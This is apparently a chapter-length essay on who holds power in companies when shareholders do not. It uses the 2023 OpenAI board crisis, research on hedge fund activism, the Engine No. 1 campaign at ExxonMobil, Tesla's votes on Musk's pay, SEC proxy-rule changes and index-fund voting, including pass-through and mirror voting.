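OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The non-profit's board governed both and chose its own members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board, and neither Microsoft nor the staff could vote for directors. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the remaining director, as chair, and he resigned from the company.

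Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. But by Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

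Saying that the directors had the power to replace Altman because the documents gave them the right would commit the vehicle fallacy. They could make the decision, but they could not get the result they wanted, which was the same organisation under someone else. Residual control rights cover a company's assets, such as its software and contracts, and nobody can own the people who know how to use them. Aghion and Tirole leave resignation out of their basic model because the manager there never loses by staying. They note that a right to quit becomes important once the superior's choice can seriously hurt the subordinate, and at OpenAI that right determined the outcome.

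The power of the staff and Microsoft was latent until that weekend. No vote or document had recorded it, and the directors apparently did not foresee how it would be used. If they had, they might have kept Altman or prepared his dismissal more carefully, and outsiders would have kept believing that the board was in charge.

The board's formal authority still forced Altman's side to negotiate. The directors could have refused to resign, at the risk of governing a company with hardly any employees, and only they could lawfully appoint their successors. Altman returned without a seat on the new board and accepted an investigation into the events, while D'Angelo stayed on the board. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he then rejoined the board.

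The people who forced the reversal had power because OpenAI would need their work, computing capacity and money, and they could credibly threaten to take these elsewhere. None of them forced it by voting shares. Ordinary shareholders of an established company cannot make the same threat, because the company received its money when it first issued the shares, and a holder who leaves in protest only sells them to somebody else.

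## What shareholders win when they fight

Shareholders who dislike a company's management can sell their shares. Heavy selling may lower the price and embarrass the managers, but it leaves the board in place. Shareholders who keep their shares can challenge management in several ways, but few of these oblige the board to act.

| What the shareholder does | What the board must do |
|---|---|
| Talks privately with directors or managers | Nothing |
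| Campaigns in public, with open letters or interviews | Nothing |
| Puts a proposal to a vote | Usually nothing, because most proposals are requests; a valid change to the bylaws binds it |
| Votes against a director who has no rival | Usually nothing; many companies make a director who loses offer to resign, but the board may refuse |
| Runs rival candidates | Seat whoever gets the most votes |
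| Sues the directors | Obey the court, if the shareholder wins |
| Sells the shares | Nothing |

More than 95 per cent of American board elections have no rival candidates, according to *Governance by Persuasion* (Brav, Jiang and Li, 2022), a survey of research on activism. Directors in these elections routinely receive over 90 per cent of the votes.

Talks and publicity work mainly through the threat of stronger action. In October 2013 the investor Carl Icahn, who owned 0.9 per cent of Apple, announced on Twitter that he had pressed its chief executive to buy back $150 billion of shares. Apple had no duty to reply, but its share price rose by nearly 3 per cent. Brav and colleagues think that boards take such demands more seriously from hedge funds than from other shareholders, because the funds are ready to follow up with a lawsuit or rival candidates for the board.

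### What activist hedge funds obtain

Hedge funds, which are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy people, have been the most forceful activists since the 1990s. Unlike ordinary mutual funds, they can put much of their money into a few companies, and their managers typically keep a fifth of any gain. They buy most of their shares shortly before announcing a campaign, at a price that already reflects the company's poor results.

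A large stake can make a campaign worth paying for. Suppose a fund buys 9 per cent of a $1 billion company, spends $1 million on a campaign, and sees the shares rise by 7 per cent. The fund gains $6.3 million on its shares. The other shareholders gain $63.7 million without paying anything, but their free-riding does not prevent the campaign, because the fund's own gain exceeds its costs.

The stake and the price rise in this example are close to the typical figures for the United States in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008). An investor there who buys more than 5 per cent of a listed company and wants to influence its management must disclose the stake and its purpose. Brav and his colleagues collected these disclosures for 2001 to 2006, searched the news for campaigns with smaller stakes, and found 1,059 interventions by 236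 funds. The target's shares beat the market by 7 to 8 per cent on average between twenty days before the disclosure and twenty days after it, and the gain did not reverse over the following year.

The price rise was probably a reaction to news of the campaign, and not only to hedge funds' skill at spotting cheap shares, because it was almost as large when investors already knew that the fund had a substantial holding. When a fund later sold its stake, the price fell only if the campaign had failed.

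The funds achieved their main goal in 40.6 per cent of cases, won major concessions in another 25.8 per cent, and failed or withdrew in 21.4 per cent. In nearly half of all interventions, the fund announced only that it would talk to management about raising the share price, so these rates are most informative where it made a specific demand. Funds that wanted the chief executive removed succeeded in 39.7 per cent of cases, and in another 29.3 per cent the chief executive stayed but adopted policies like those the fund wanted. Funds that wanted a company to drop its takeover defences succeeded outright in only 21.7 per cent of cases.

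A fund can win board seats without a vote, as Pirate Capital did at James River Coal. In November 2005 Pirate disclosed that it owned 7.9 per cent of the company. Three months later it called the senior managers unfit for their jobs and demanded that the board consider a sale and cancel its poison pill. The board hired an investment bank to look for buyers. In August 2006 the board gave Pirate three seats, and Pirate withdrew the proposals it had prepared for the annual meeting.

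The funds chose these fights, so these success rates overstate how often a shareholder could win at an average company. Activists prefer companies with poor results and many institutional shareholders, who are more likely to listen to them. The rates also exclude boards that give way before anyone attacks them. The 2022 survey by Brav and colleagues describes research in which companies similar to the targets changed their policies and improved somewhat, apparently to avoid becoming targets. Shareholders' latent power would explain these changes, but the companies might also have been responding to the same industry trends as the targets.

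Few activists try to take over the board. In half the cases in the 2008 study, the fund never held more than 9.1 per cent of the shares, so it needed either the managers' cooperation or other shareholders' votes. When a contest for board seats reaches a vote, the challenger wins at least one seat nearly half the time.

### Whether the companies do better

Martin Lipton, whose law firm developed the poison pill, has long argued that activists raise the share price for a while by cutting investment that a company needs later. He challenged researchers to look beyond the first two years.

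*The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) followed about 2,000 interventions from 1994 to 2007 for five years each. The target companies were doing worse than others in their industry when the activists arrived. Three, four and five years later, they performed better than at the start, especially when measured by market value relative to assets. Their shares did not lag behind the market over the five years, or in the three years after an activist cut its stake below 5 per cent. The same was true of the campaigns that critics dislike most, in which funds used hostile tactics or pressed a company to borrow more and invest less.

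In the best critical study, *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2018), deHaan, Larcker and McClure accept that activism does little harm but doubt that it does much good. They examined 1,964 interventions between 1994 and 2011. With each company weighted equally, the targets' shares beat comparable ones by an average of 5.9 per cent over two years. But the smallest fifth of the targets, worth $22 million each on average, produced nearly all of this gain. The other four fifths lost a statistically insignificant 1.6 per cent.

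The average return across companies can differ from the return on all the money invested in them. If nine companies worth $20 million each rise by 10 per cent and one worth $10 billion falls by 1 per cent, the average gain is 8.9 per cent, but shareholders as a group lose $82 million. When deHaan and his co-authors weighted companies by size, they found no significant long-term gain or loss.

DeHaan and colleagues also questioned the evidence on profits. Companies often attract activists after an unusual run of results, and a company whose profits have just fallen sharply may partly recover without an activist. Researchers who compared it with a company that had the same profits but a steady record would wrongly credit the activist with that recovery. When deHaan and colleagues compared each target with a company that had a similar recent trend, the improvement disappeared.

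Nearly all the lasting gains went to shareholders of the 19 per cent of targets that another company later bought. These targets returned 26.4 per cent over two years, weighted by size. Similarly, in the 2008 study, demands to put a company up for sale raised share prices most, while demands about pay or the board's independence had no clear effect. Activists therefore seem to make money for other shareholders mainly by bringing about takeovers.

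How much power activists have is separate from whether they use it well. A board that sells the company under pressure from a shareholder with a 9 per cent stake has given way on one of the largest decisions it can make, even if the price turns out to be poor.

### Three seats at ExxonMobil

In 2021 a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 nominated four candidates for the twelve-member board of ExxonMobil. It argued that the oil company had invested badly and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Three of the four won seats, although the fund owned 0.02 per cent of the shares. Clarence Mackay, whose stake in AT&T was 250 times as large, had failed to win a seat on its board.

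Engine No. 1 had almost no votes of its own. It won because large institutions supported it. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each voted for some of its candidates. Mackay had needed the votes of thousands of people he could hardly reach, but by 2021 a challenger could make its case to a few dozen professional investors. Those investors already had enough votes to change the board, but none of them had nominated candidates.

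Engine No. 1's campaign makes little sense as a bet on ExxonMobil's shares alone. A fund with a 0.02 per cent stake would need the company's value to rise by $50 billion to recover $10 million of campaign costs. Engine No. 1 presumably expected the publicity to help its other business. If challengers depend on such motives, institutions will often have nobody to vote for except the board's own candidates.

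Three directors cannot control a board of twelve. In October 2023 ExxonMobil agreed to buy Pioneer, another oil producer, for about $60 billion, which suggests it was not preparing to leave oil. The new directors may have thought the purchase was a good investment, and as at Airgas, they were free to use their own judgement once elected.

### Tesla's votes on Elon Musk's pay

Shareholders of the car maker Tesla have repeatedly voted to give its dominant chief executive, Elon Musk, more pay. In 2018 the board offered him options on 12 per cent of the company's shares, in twelve parts that depended on ambitious targets. The shareholders other than Musk approved the plan by a majority, and Tesla had met all the targets by early 2023, according to Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025) in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*.

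A shareholder who owned nine shares sued Musk and the directors over the award, according to the Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court’s Tesla decision* (2025). In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in his favour and cancelled the award. It held that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder and had not shown that the award, initially valued at about $56 billion, was fair to the company, according to O'Connell (2025) in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package*. The shareholder vote did not save the plan, because Tesla had told shareholders that directors with close ties to Musk were independent.

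In June 2024 the shareholders approved the same pay again and voted to move Tesla's legal home from Delaware to Texas. The Chancery judge ruled that a second vote could not undo the judgment. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award, because cancelling it could not return both sides to where they had been in 2018. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) points out that the justices decided the appeal on the narrowest ground. They did not rule on whether the pay was fair or whether the shareholders had validly ratified it.

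By then shareholders had approved a far larger award. In November 2025 more than three quarters of the votes cast supported a package that could reach $1 trillion. NBR's *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk’s $1.8tr pay package* (2025) gives the sum in New Zealand dollars. Musk receives the package's shares, about 423.7 million, only if Tesla meets its targets, and by May 2026 he had earned no shares, according to IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026). On 3 December 2026 shareholders endorsed the 2025 pay in an advisory vote and re-elected Musk as a director for three years, according to 李 (2026), in *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任、称不能保证与SpaceX达成合并*.

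Tesla's shareholders could have refused the 2018 and 2025 awards, which needed their approval, so these votes do not show that shareholders are powerless. Most may have thought Musk was worth the money, since Tesla's value had risen enormously under him.

But refusing could also have cost shareholders a lot of money. Before the 2025 vote, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned them that Musk might leave if they rejected his pay package. A shareholder who expects his departure to cut the share price by a quarter will accept a package that costs a tenth of the shares' value, even if they think a fifth of that pay would be generous. Like OpenAI's staff, Musk gained power from being hard to replace. Shareholders could decide whether to approve his pay, but his ability to leave limited how far they could bargain over the amount.

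The right to sue also protects individual shareholders who would lose any vote. In this case, a majority wanted Musk to have the money, but a man with nine shares won a court order that kept it from him for nearly two years.

### The case for and against more power

In *The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power* (2005), Lucian Bebchuk proposed that shareholders should be able to initiate major changes themselves, such as amending the charter, reincorporating in another state, or ordering a sale, instead of only approving what the board puts forward. He did not expect them to use this power often, because directors who knew that shareholders could act would offer the changes first.

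His second article, *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise* (2007), disputed the usual reply that unhappy shareholders can elect a new board. Challengers tried to replace the directors of sizeable companies only a few times a year, because they paid their own costs while the board used the company's money. He wanted companies to repay challengers who attracted enough votes, and he wanted shareholders to be able to replace a whole board at once.

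Stephen Bainbridge answered that shareholders had spent decades buying into companies governed by boards without demanding these powers, which suggests that they value letting the board have the final say. He also expected most shareholders to stay passive whatever rights they had. The new powers would then go to the few with a private reason to use them, such as a union pension fund in a dispute over wages. Bebchuk replies to this kind of objection that a fund with a private aim still has to persuade a majority.

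Leo Strine, a Delaware judge and later the state's chief justice, was willing to make elections easier to contest, but he did not want managers to face the constant possibility of a referendum. He observed that the people who vote most of the shares manage other people's savings, and may care more about this year's results than the savers do. In a 2010 article, which Bebchuk and colleagues cite, he warned that activists might pursue aims other than a company's lasting profitability.

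The hedge fund studies weaken the prediction that stronger shareholders will ruin companies, since neither Bebchuk's team nor its critics found long-term losses. They give less support to the hope that more power would make shareholders much richer. They also cover only the rights that shareholders already had, and hedge funds with their own money at stake might behave differently from voters in a referendum. Tesla doesn't fit either side's view very well, because its shareholders were far from passive but used their votes to strengthen Elon Musk, whom they might have restrained.

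### Rights that others can change

Shareholders' powers depend on laws and company rules that other people can change. In March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had left or threatened to leave, Delaware narrowed its definition of a controlling stockholder. Someone with less than a third of the votes now qualifies only if they have a right to choose most of the board. Musk had about 22 per cent in 2018, so the ruling that made him prove his pay was fair would be much harder to obtain today. The new law also protects most deals with a controlling stockholder if either independent directors or the other shareholders approve them. Courts previously required both approvals before deferring to the board.

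Texas went further in May 2025, letting listed companies bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they own a set fraction of the stock, up to 3 per cent. Tesla adopted the 3 per cent limit within days. To bring such a suit against its directors, shareholders must now together hold a stake that was worth more than $30 billion at the time, so a holder of nine shares cannot sue alone. Sherman and Neely (2025) note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* that the court's ruling for Musk left open several of the questions that had encouraged companies to leave Delaware.

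The right to put proposals to other shareholders is also in doubt. Rule 14a-8, a federal rule from the 1940s, requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in the voting papers it sends out. Someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can qualify. On 16 September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed to abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues mainly that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority.

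State law may give shareholders a much weaker right to make proposals than federal rules do. Texas already lets some companies require anyone who makes a proposal to hold $1 million in shares, 500 times the federal minimum, or 3 per cent of the company's shares. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report fears of a "race to bottom" between states and say that a lawsuit could delay the SEC's change.

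The SEC's plan would also affect proposals that a company leaves off its voting form. Managers could use a shareholder's proxy to vote against such a proposal unless the shareholder ticked a box to stop them. A blank box would then add to the board's votes, just as an unmarked proxy form did in Means's day.

The rule was still in force at the start of December 2026. McRitchie (2026), who campaigns against the proposal to abolish it, writes in *Lobby Day* that the public had until 20 November to comment and that the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season of annual meetings. The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year. McRitchie objects that the SEC did not put a value on what shareholders would lose.

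Shareholders were making fewer proposals even before this. Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that they submitted about 789 in 2026, down from 951 the year before. In February 2025 the SEC had made it easier for companies to exclude proposals, and in November its staff stopped ruling on most exclusions. Average support for proposals meanwhile rose from 24.3 to 27.9 per cent, according to Broadridge, a company that processes shareholders' votes.

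That rise could have happened without shareholders becoming more rebellious, because the number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47 per cent, and these are the least popular kind. At large and medium-sized companies in 2025, they received 11.6 per cent support on average, compared with 29.1 per cent for governance proposals and 19.7 per cent overall, according to Stewart's *US Proxy-Voting Trends*. Removing 47 per cent of the environmental and social proposals, with no change in votes on the rest, would have raised the overall average to about 22 per cent.

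Boards are also finding new ways to collect votes. On 29 September 2026 the SEC's staff allowed Tesla to offer small shareholders a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every meeting until they cancel it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, reports that the programme offers no instruction to vote against the board. Shareholders can exclude mergers and contested elections from the instruction, and can override it on any single vote. ExxonMobil had already obtained permission for a similar programme.

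These votes could matter soon, because Tesla is discussing a merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The merger would need votes from more than half of all Tesla's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026), so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. If Musk can vote his stake of nearly a fifth, the board needs about three eighths of the remaining shares. Every small holder who signs up without excluding mergers turns a likely abstention into a vote for the deal. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad, by contrast, had to ask their shareholders for a new form every year.

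## Index funds and the votes of other people's shares

When Americans own shares through a fund, as many do, the proxy form goes to the fund, and the firm that manages the fund usually decides how to vote. This adds a second separation to the one Berle and Means described, because the fund manager casts the votes while savers bear nearly all the gains and losses on the shares.

### One saver's hundred dollars

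An index fund buys shares in every company in a stock market index, such as the S&P 500, and charges little because it doesn't pick stocks. Suppose a saver puts $10,000 into such a fund. If a company makes up 1 per cent of the index, $100 of the saver's money goes into its shares. The fund owns those shares, and the saver owns part of the fund. If the shares rise by 10 per cent, the saver gains $10. A manager who charges 0.03 per cent collects 3 cents a year on the $100 before the rise and 3.3 cents a year after it.

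An index fund's board hires a management firm under a contract that normally includes authority to vote the fund's shares. A small team at the firm handles stewardship, which means voting shares and talking with companies on investors' behalf. The team applies one voting policy to thousands of companies. *Opt-In Stewardship* points out that funds vote the shares although their investors receive the economic benefit. If a saver invests through a workplace pension plan, the employer has usually chosen which funds are available.

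A saver who dislikes how a fund votes can move to another fund, but another manager will vote the shares there. Vanguard's savers also own the manager, because they own the funds and the funds own the firm. This ownership is nominal too, and gives them little more say over how the $100 of shares is voted.

### How many votes three firms cast

The Big Three index-fund managers are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) found that their average combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 5.2 per cent in 1998 to 20.5 per cent in 2017. In 2018 they cast about 25 per cent of the votes in director elections, more than their stake, because they vote nearly all their shares and many other holders do not. Bebchuk and Hirst expected their share of the votes to reach about 34 per cent within a decade and 41 per cent within two if past trends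 continued.

If their share had grown in a straight line towards that projection, the three firms would have about 32 per cent of the votes in 2026. Recent estimates are lower, though they measure different things. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026), in *Mirror Voting*, say that index funds cast roughly a quarter of the votes at America's largest companies. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* says the three firms hold roughly 20 per cent of the American stock market. *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) puts their holding in the S&P 500 at 15 to 16 per cent, but adds that this understates their influence on votes. None of these estimates repeats Bebchuk and Hirst's count or shows the growth they projected.

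### What a manager earns from a better-run company

Suppose an index-fund manager holds 8 per cent of a $50 billion company, a stake of $4 billion. If better directors would make the company worth 1 per cent more, the fund's investors would gain $40 million. At a fee of 0.03 per cent, the manager would earn an extra $12,000 a year, so a $1 million campaign to elect those directors would take 83 years to pay for itself. A hedge fund manager with the same stake, who keeps a fifth of any gain, would earn $8 million.

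Competition further weakens the incentive. Rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much from the campaign without paying for it, and savers choose index funds largely on cost. An index fund also cannot threaten to sell, because it must hold whatever is in the index.

Actual spending fits this account. BlackRock has the largest stewardship team, with about seventy people. For every $1 billion invested in a company, it devotes fewer than four working days and $5,000 a year to stewardship there, according to figures from Bebchuk and Hirst that Hu and colleagues cite. Vanguard and State Street spend about half as much.

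An index-fund manager has more to gain from voting policies that apply to every company it holds. If a manager with $4 trillion in shares adopted a voting rule that made every company worth 0.1 per cent more, its investors would gain $4 billion and its own fees would rise by $1.2 million a year. The manager therefore has some reason to take a general position on an issue such as staggered boards, but hardly any reason to study whether a particular company should sell a division.

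### Deciding contests that others start

These managers can have a large influence on contested votes despite their weak incentives. If the Big Three cast 25 per cent of the votes, a challenger needs two thirds of the remaining votes to win when all three support the board, but only one third when all three support the challenger. If they cast 41 per cent, the challenger needs about 85 per cent of the remaining votes if they oppose it and about 15 per cent if they support it.

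In 2018 the law professor John Coates warned that about a dozen people would soon have practical power over most American public companies, which he called the "problem of twelve". A year earlier, Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo had found that the Big Three together were the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of S&P 500 companies. Their figure depends on treating three competing firms as one holder. Robert Gordon and the federal inquiry of 1940 disagreed over the same kind of choice.

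Coates worries that fund managers will use their power too much, whereas Bebchuk and Hirst expect them to defer to company managers, partly because of the incentives above. On both views, a board's safety depends on a few fund managers.

Researchers disagree about how index-fund ownership affects companies. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim, in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (2016), used the cutoff between the Russell 1000, an index of the largest companies, and the Russell 2000, an index of the next largest. Companies just below the cutoff attract much more index-fund money than companies of nearly the same size just above it. They found that companies with more of this money had more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights. Davidson Heath and colleagues, in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (2022), isolated the effect of indexing in a different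 way. They found that index funds sided with management on contentious votes more often than actively managed funds did, and that boards became less independent as index ownership grew. The two studies directly contradict each other on board independence, but both can be right about general rules such as takeover defences, where funds can apply a standing policy with little effort.

Index funds also own shares in competing companies, which is called common ownership. An investor who owns shares in every airline gains little when one cuts fares to take customers from another, so it has little reason to want a price war. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data and attributed the pattern to airlines' market shares instead of their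 owners. The dispute continues. Common ownership could raise fares without any shareholder giving an airline orders, if large shareholders did not press for tougher competition.

### How the large managers vote

Large fund managers mostly support boards. The research firm Morningstar compared the ten largest American fund managers with the next forty over the three years to June 2025, and Stewart reports that the ten largest were more favourable to management. Morningstar calls this divergence the opposite of coordinated activity. That is fair for the fifty firms as a group, but it does not show that the Big Three vote independently of one another. The top ten also include firms known for picking stocks, such as Capital Group and T. Rowe Price, so the difference may have more to do with size than with indexing.

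Shareholders' average support for environmental and social resolutions fell from 18.8 per cent in 2023 to 11.6 per cent in 2025. Semafor reports that in contests for board seats, Vanguard supported 8.6 per cent of challengers' nominees, State Street 11 per cent and BlackRock 14 per cent. Some of these nominees may have been poor candidates, but the rates suggest that the support three of them won at ExxonMobil in 2021 was unusual.

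All three fund managers also removed references to board diversity from their 2026 voting policies and now ask for less disclosure about sustainability, according to Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season*. The changes came after years of attacks from Republican politicians, which suggests that the managers, despite their power over companies, are open to pressure themselves.

Some of that pressure came from the SEC. American investors with more than 5 per cent of a company may file a short disclosure form if they are not trying to influence control. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that an investor might lose this right by pressing management, for example by making its vote for directors depend on whether the company adopts a particular policy. According to *Opt-In Stewardship*, Vanguard alone held blocks of 5 per cent or more in 468 of the S&P 500 companies, so losing the short form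 would burden it heavily. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies, then resumed them more cautiously.

The staff's guidance did not restrict how fund managers vote, but it discouraged them from threatening to withhold their support. This may make little difference for general policies, because a board can read a manager's published voting policy and predict which decisions would lose that manager's support. A demand specific to one company is harder to convey without stating it directly.

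The largest managers are also splitting their stewardship teams. BlackRock set up a separate team for its actively managed funds, and Vanguard decided to divide its work between two advisory businesses with separate voting policies. If a manager's 9 per cent block is split into two that may vote on opposite sides, each has less power over the board, but the split makes no difference when both follow similar policies.

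### Handing the vote back to savers

Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors decide how the manager votes their part of the fund's shares. BlackRock began offering it to institutions in 2022, and Vanguard started a programme for individual savers the next year. In most programmes, savers pick a voting policy from a short menu instead of voting on each proposal, and the manager applies it to their part of the fund's shares in every company.

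Few savers have taken up the offer. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, put participation in Vanguard's pilot at 2 per cent of eligible investors. Hu and colleagues put it at just under 4 per cent, based on 40,000 of the million or more people invited by the end of 2024. At BlackRock, institutional clients with about a quarter of the eligible money enrolled, but fewer than 5 per cent of individuals did.

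Vanguard (2026) reported that participants in the programme rose from 82,000 in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026. The programme had also grown, and the 507,000 were only about 2.3 per cent of the 22 million investors Vanguard had counted as eligible in February 2026. Their $151 billion was nearly 4 per cent of eligible assets. The rate of close to 10 per cent that Vanguard had claimed in 2025 was a share of assets and covered only clients who hold their funds directly with the firm.

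The choices of those who do take part have moved towards boards.

| Policy chosen, weighted by assets | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 17% | 38% |
| Vote as the fund's manager would | 36% | 28% |
| Follow an environmental and social policy | 45% | 12% |
| Follow a policy focused on wealth | not offered | 22% |
| Copy other shareholders' votes | not offered | 1% |

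The table shows that taking votes from fund managers can strengthen company managers. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that two shareholder proposals that passed in 2024 would have failed if Vanguard's programme had covered all indexed assets. The table does not show that individual savers changed their minds, because many participants in 2026 were new.

Pass-through voting also brings back the passivity that Berle and Means's successors described. At a conference reported in ECGI's *2026 Global Corporate Governance Colloquium* (2026), the law professor Dorothy Lund cautioned that spreading out a large holder's power has drawbacks, since concentrated ownership reduces rational apathy. Choosing a policy once takes less effort than studying every ballot, but a saver with $100 in a company has almost no financial reason to make even that choice. Fulay and colleagues discuss a proposal to have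 about 150 randomly chosen investors draft guidelines for the manager. They also make their own suggestion, AI representatives that would learn each saver's preferences.

### Permission not to vote

Until recently, most fund managers believed they had to vote on nearly every proposal. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), who heads the SEC's investment-management division, traces the practice to a 1988 Labor Department letter that treated voting a pension plan's shares as part of managing its assets. In 2003, the SEC adopted a rule on voting in clients' best interests. Managers responded by voting on everything, and many bought recommendations from proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which research ballots for investors.

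In early December 2026, the SEC told managers in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* that they need not accept authority to vote any client's shares. A manager and an index fund can agree that the manager will not vote, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, adds that the manager can pass votes through to savers or use mirror voting, which means casting the fund's votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders.

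The manager must disclose the arrangement fully and obtain the client's informed consent. But the client is the fund, and the SEC notes that the fund's board has authority to set the scope of voting, so no one has to ask the savers for their consent.

### Who gains when funds stop voting

Suppose index funds hold a quarter of a company's shares, all the other shareholders vote, and 45 per cent of their votes favour a proposal from the board. Whether the proposal passes then depends on whether the funds support it.

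| What the index funds do | For, as % of all shares | Against, as % of all shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the board | 58.75 | 41.25 | Passes |
| Mirror the other votes | 45 | 55 | Fails |
| Stay away | 33.75 | 41.25 | Fails |
| Vote "abstain", where that counts as a no | 33.75 | 66.25 | Fails |

Here the board's opponents gain when the funds withdraw. If the funds would have supported a challenger's proposal, the challenger would lose under the same figures. Since index funds usually support boards, withdrawal should help challengers more often than it hurts them, but a campaign like Engine No. 1's would lose its most important voters.

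The remaining shareholders gain in every case, because each of their votes counts for a third more. A founder with 20 per cent of the votes would have nearly 27 per cent. The small shareholders at ExxonMobil or Tesla who have signed up to vote automatically with the board would gain influence too, and a mirroring fund would copy their votes.

Hu and colleagues recalculated the results of 644,954 votes from 2005 to 2025. If index funds had always followed management, 1,439 results would have changed. Following ISS would have changed 2,890, nearly all of them against management, while mirroring other shareholders' votes would have changed only 12. This last figure is weak evidence that mirroring is harmless, because the calculation assumes that index funds had split their votes in the same proportions as all shareholders at each meeting. The other shareholders must then have split that way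 too, so copying them could hardly change anything. In their current abstract, Hu and colleagues more cautiously report that mirroring would have changed fewer than half a per cent of outcomes, which could still be up to about 3,200 votes in a sample of this size.

Atkinson and Macey (2026), in *Mirroring the Market*, show that mirroring can also pass a resolution when most other shareholders don't vote. In their example, an index fund holds 50 of a company's 100 shares, and only one of the other 50 is voted, in favour of a resolution. The fund votes all its shares the same way, and the resolution passes with 51 votes. Without the fund, too few shares would have been present for a valid meeting.

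Mergers usually need votes from a majority of all shares, so the effect matters even when turnout is reasonable. Suppose an index fund holds 30 per cent of a company and mirrors the votes of the other shareholders, of whom holders of 42 per cent vote. A merger then passes once about 69 per cent of the votes cast by those other shareholders favour it. Those supporters would hold only 29 per cent of the company, well under half of the shares outside the fund. Atkinson and Macey want funds to adjust to each voting rule and sometimes stay away, but this could leave some meetings without a quorum, the minimum attendance. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3 per cent of meetings would lack one if index funds took no part. An earlier version of the paper containing that estimate put the figure at 10 per cent.

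All these calculations hold other people's behaviour fixed. *House of Mirrors* (Lund and Talley, 2026) examines how mirror voting could change strategy. An activist who knows that index funds will copy other shareholders' votes has more reason to buy votes before a contest, because each vote bought also shifts some of the funds' votes.

### Owners, agents or a new group in control

The funds hold the shares and savers receive nearly all the gains, so fund managers are not owners in any useful sense. They owe legal duties of care and loyalty to the funds, and economists would call them the savers' agents. But most savers cannot tell them how to vote the shares, and have as little reason to monitor them as the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders had to monitor its board.

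None of the Big Three alone has control in Means's sense at a typical company, and they do not nominate their own candidates. Together, they can often decide which side wins once someone else forces a contest. This gives them a share in what Means called joint control, although they do not use it at most annual meetings, and a fund's board can now agree to give it up.

The nearest predecessor of index fund firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard is the proxy committee of Means's day. A company's managers picked that committee themselves, but they do not choose the index fund firms, and they have to win those firms' votes in a close contest.

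## Who holds the power if shareholders do not

According to the argument against shareholder power, managers hold whatever power shareholders lack. Pyramid owners, takeover bidders, fund managers and OpenAI's employees have all held some of the power, which counts against this inference, and Means allowed that several groups may share control. James Burnham, an American philosopher who broke with Marxism in 1940, defended the inference most boldly. Other writers have since argued that no individual holds the power of a large company.

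### Burnham's managers

In *The Managerial Revolution*, Burnham (1941) predicted that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. He defined a ruling class by its control over the means of production, such as factories, mines and railways. Its members can deny other people access to them, with the help of the police and courts if necessary, and they receive a larger share of the output. Control of access and a larger share usually go together, so Burnham thought the easiest way to identify a society's rulers was to see who had the highest incomes.

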